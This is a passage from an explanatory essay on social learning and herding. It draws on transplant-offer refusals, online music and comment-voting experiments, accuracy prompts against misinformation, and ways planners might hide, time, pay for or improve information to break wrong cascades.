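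She then simulated 10,000 kidneys and counted how often patients chose as they would have if they had known the kidney's true quality. They did so 88.2% of the time using only their own information, 89.1% when they also saw refusals, and 97.3% when they saw the private information behind those refusals. A patient may refuse a good kidney because it is a poor tissue match, and patients further down the queue can't tell this from a refusal over quality. In practice, the information would have to reach doctors, since transplant centres turn down offers on patients' behalf. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that they did so in a study of 14 million kidney offers from 2008 to 2015.

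### Experiments with popularity

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) ran eight copies of an online music market at the same time. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people. Some visitors saw only the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads, so quality couldn't explain why a song did better in one than in another.

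Showing download counts made hits bigger and harder to predict, especially when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts came first in one group that saw them and 40th in another.

Over five months, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake vote, up or down, as soon as users posted them. A fake up vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Other users corrected the fake down votes. Herding appeared in comments on politics and business but not on economics.

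Random assignment rules out the explanation that better comments attracted more votes. But it doesn't show whether viewers learned from the votes, enjoyed agreeing with others or paid more attention to comments that looked popular.

### Hiding, correcting and timing information

A site can hide its download counts until enough people have chosen independently. Suppose two songs are equally good and each starts with one download. Each listener downloads one of them, with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In 80% of runs, one song ends up with more than 60% of the downloads. If the site hides the counts from the first 100 listeners, who then choose at random, this happens in only about 15% of runs.

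Hiding information can also harm the people who would have used it. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (Doval, Echenique and colleagues, 2024) studied 32,786 lung offers from 548 donors. For 47% of donors, every patient refused. Patients give a provisional answer before they learn their place in the queue and a final answer afterwards. Their place had no measurable effect on the provisional answer, but each place further back lowered the odds of a final yes by about 5%.

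Doval and colleagues used an estimated model to predict what would happen if patients never learned their place in the queue. Patients would accept more lungs, both good and bad, but the average benefit per transplant would fall and lungs would take longer to allocate. Giving patients the private information of those ahead of them would produce the highest average benefit and the fastest allocation. These averages exclude patients who receive no transplant, some of whom might prefer a mediocre lung to none. Medical researchers have called for a randomised trial in which some centres don't know their patients' places.

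A site that keeps its counts visible can correct them for how many people saw each option. Suppose 1,000 people see a song at the top of the page and 100 download it, while 100 people see a song further down and 20 download it. The top song has five times as many downloads, but the lower one was downloaded by twice the share of people who saw it. Dividing by views, as in Zhao's theory of selective visibility, doesn't correct for copying, because visitors who saw the top song also saw that it was popular. A site could show a small random group the songs in random order without counts, and rank songs by that group's choices. Those choices would be independent evidence, like those of the doctors who never looked at what their colleagues prescribed.

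Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even weak public news can end a cascade, so the timing of an agency's evidence matters. Suppose a health agency has one trial result, no more accurate than a doctor's 70% signal. If it publishes the result at the start, the result takes Ada's place in the line, and the herd is still right 75% of the time. If it waits until a herd has formed, a contrary result sends the doctors back to their own signals, and the final herd is right 83% of the time. With two results, publishing both at the start gives 81%, while publishing them one at a time, each after the doctors have settled, gives 86%.

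Doctors who choose during the delay lack evidence that already exists, which is hard to defend if the treatment might be dangerous. If doctors neglect redundancy, the agency would also have to publish soon after the herd begins, before they become too confident for one trial to sway them.

### Paying for dissent and for better evidence

People who go against a herd may reveal useful information, so a planner might pay them to do it. Suppose Ada and Ben have both prescribed a treatment. A doctor with an unfavourable signal is still 57% sure that it works. If everyone who declines receives a bonus worth 14% of the value of a correct decision, she declines, while a doctor with a favourable signal still prescribes, so their choices reveal their signals again. To keep this working, the bonus has to rise to 51% after one more prescription and to 76% after another.

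With the unbounded signals that Brandl and colleagues study, a planner with a finite budget for bonuses can't make an inefficient line efficient, even by also controlling what people learn about earlier choices. The budget must cover every bonus offered, claimed or not. Actual spending can be as small as the planner likes, because the planner can design the offers so that people rarely claim them. With 70% signals, the payments would be much larger, since three doctors in ten would claim each bonus even if the treatment worked. People must also believe that the planner could always pay.

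Paying people to investigate has a different risk. In *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025), people decide whether to test a claim, and a bounty may cover the cost. One failed investigation can start a cascade. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an investigation finds proof 60% of the time if it is true and never if it is false. After one failure, the claim still has a 29% chance of being true. Favourable evidence that is right 70% of the time raises this only to 48%, so everyone rejects the claim even if their own evidence supports it.

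A planner could instead improve people's private signals. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, study how to divide a fixed budget between improving signal accuracy for good products and for bad ones. Everyone in the line gets the same improved signals. The chances below come from their formulas and assume that people with balanced evidence follow their own signals.

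| Accuracy if the product is good | Accuracy if the product is bad | Chance that the herd is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 71% | 76% |
| 70% | 80% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% |

A small improvement in accuracy on one side makes the herd less accurate because a purchase becomes slightly stronger evidence than an unfavourable signal. So if the first person buys, everyone after her buys too, whatever their own signals. Wu and colleagues prove that the best plan is either to put the whole improvement into the side that is already more accurate or to make the two sides equally accurate. When both sides start at 70% and there are ten percentage points to allocate, splitting them evenly is much better than putting them all on one side.

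If the budget can improve only one person's signal, it matters when that person chooses. Suppose one doctor's signal is right 80% of the time and the others' are right 70% of the time. Everyone knows which doctor has the better signal, and the others toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. If she chooses first, everyone copies her and the herd is right 80% of the time. If she chooses after a herd has formed, she can break it, and the final herd is right 87% of the time. When people talk to one another instead of choosing in turn, informing several people who are close together in the network wastes part of the budget, as in the Karnataka simulations.

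### Prompting people to think about accuracy

Many people share news without reading it, so a reminder to consider whether it is true might help. Gordon Pennycook, Ziv Epstein, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2021) found that participants rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were willing to share them only 6 points more often. The researchers then sent a private message to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links from unreliable sites, asking them to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next day, these users shared news from somewhat more reliable sources.

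Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden (2021) repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook and others on prompting people to think about accuracy before sharing COVID-19 headlines. They found no effect among their first 701 participants, but a small one after adding 882 more. Pennycook and David Rand (2022) combined 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%. In 2024, supporters and critics of the method jointly analysed 21 studies with 27,828 participants. Prompts improved what Republicans said they would share in all 70 versions of the analysis, but in half of them the effect differed significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

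Hause Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the idea through advertising in an experiment with 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the advertisements reduced the chance of sharing it again in the next hour by 2.6%. On Twitter, several prompts a day for more than a week reduced the chance of sharing misinformation by 3.7% to 6.3%. These effects are smaller than the 10% reduction in the survey experiments. But the advertisements cost little to show, and they don't require a site to decide which stories are false.

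### Teaching people to read a herd

A prompt directs people's attention to accuracy, but someone who believes a false story will still share it. *Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) models education that corrects redundancy neglect, the failure to allow for people copying one another. People choose in turn, and each can pay for education before choosing. Those without it may also overrate the accuracy of other people's signals. The cost varies from person to person, and each person pays if the gain in her chance of being right is worth more than the cost.

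Suppose two doctors prescribe a treatment on their own evidence and ten others copy them. Four doctors who are known to rely only on their own patients then refuse. An uneducated doctor counts twelve prescriptions against four refusals and is almost certain that the treatment works. An educated doctor ignores the copies, counts two against four, and is 84.5% sure that it fails. Education raises a doctor's chance of being right by 69 percentage points. If the cost of education is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten times the value of a correct decision, 6.9% of doctors pay for it, and it takes about 14 doctors on average for one to go against the herd. A subsidy worth one correct decision reduces that to six.

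Fedyaeva and colleagues prove in general that false herds break in this way, provided education stays valuable enough and educated people are likely enough to dissent. But they count a herd as broken once one educated person dissents. The next uneducated doctor would still see far more prescriptions than refusals, and so would prescribe. Education that only corrects reasoning also does nothing in the simplest line of doctors, where naive and rational people choose alike. People in the model buy education according to its true value, which they could calculate only if they already knew how to read the record correctly.

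### What people see and how they reason

Changing what people see can help them even if they don't notice their own biases. A patient who learns why others refused a kidney doesn't have to work out how much their refusals overlap, and a listener who sees no download counts can't give them too much weight. This approach requires someone to control the display, and the benefit ends when people get their information elsewhere. People can apply better reasoning to any source, but only if they are paying attention, and accuracy prompts have had only small effects outside surveys.

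Correcting one bias can make another worse. Suppose five colleagues decide independently whether to prescribe a treatment, and four do. A doctor whose own evidence is unfavourable should still be 84.5% sure that it works. If she discounts the evidence from her colleagues' choices by 54%, she prescribes it. If a course on herding then teaches her to halve the weight she still gives to those choices, she refuses, although the treatment probably works. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar side effect in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, where common measures against misinformation made people more sceptical of true information as well as false.

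People who can correct herding can also cause it. Zhang describes how Sony Ericsson sent trained actresses to bars in 2002 to use its new phones, so that onlookers would think the phones were already popular. Wu and colleagues cite research by Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) on designers who serve their own interests by choosing which signals people receive.

Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effect of false popularity by reversing the download counts in their music market, so that the least popular song appeared the most popular. Most songs then became more or less popular in line with the false counts. The very best songs eventually recovered, but visitors to the manipulated markets downloaded fewer songs in total.
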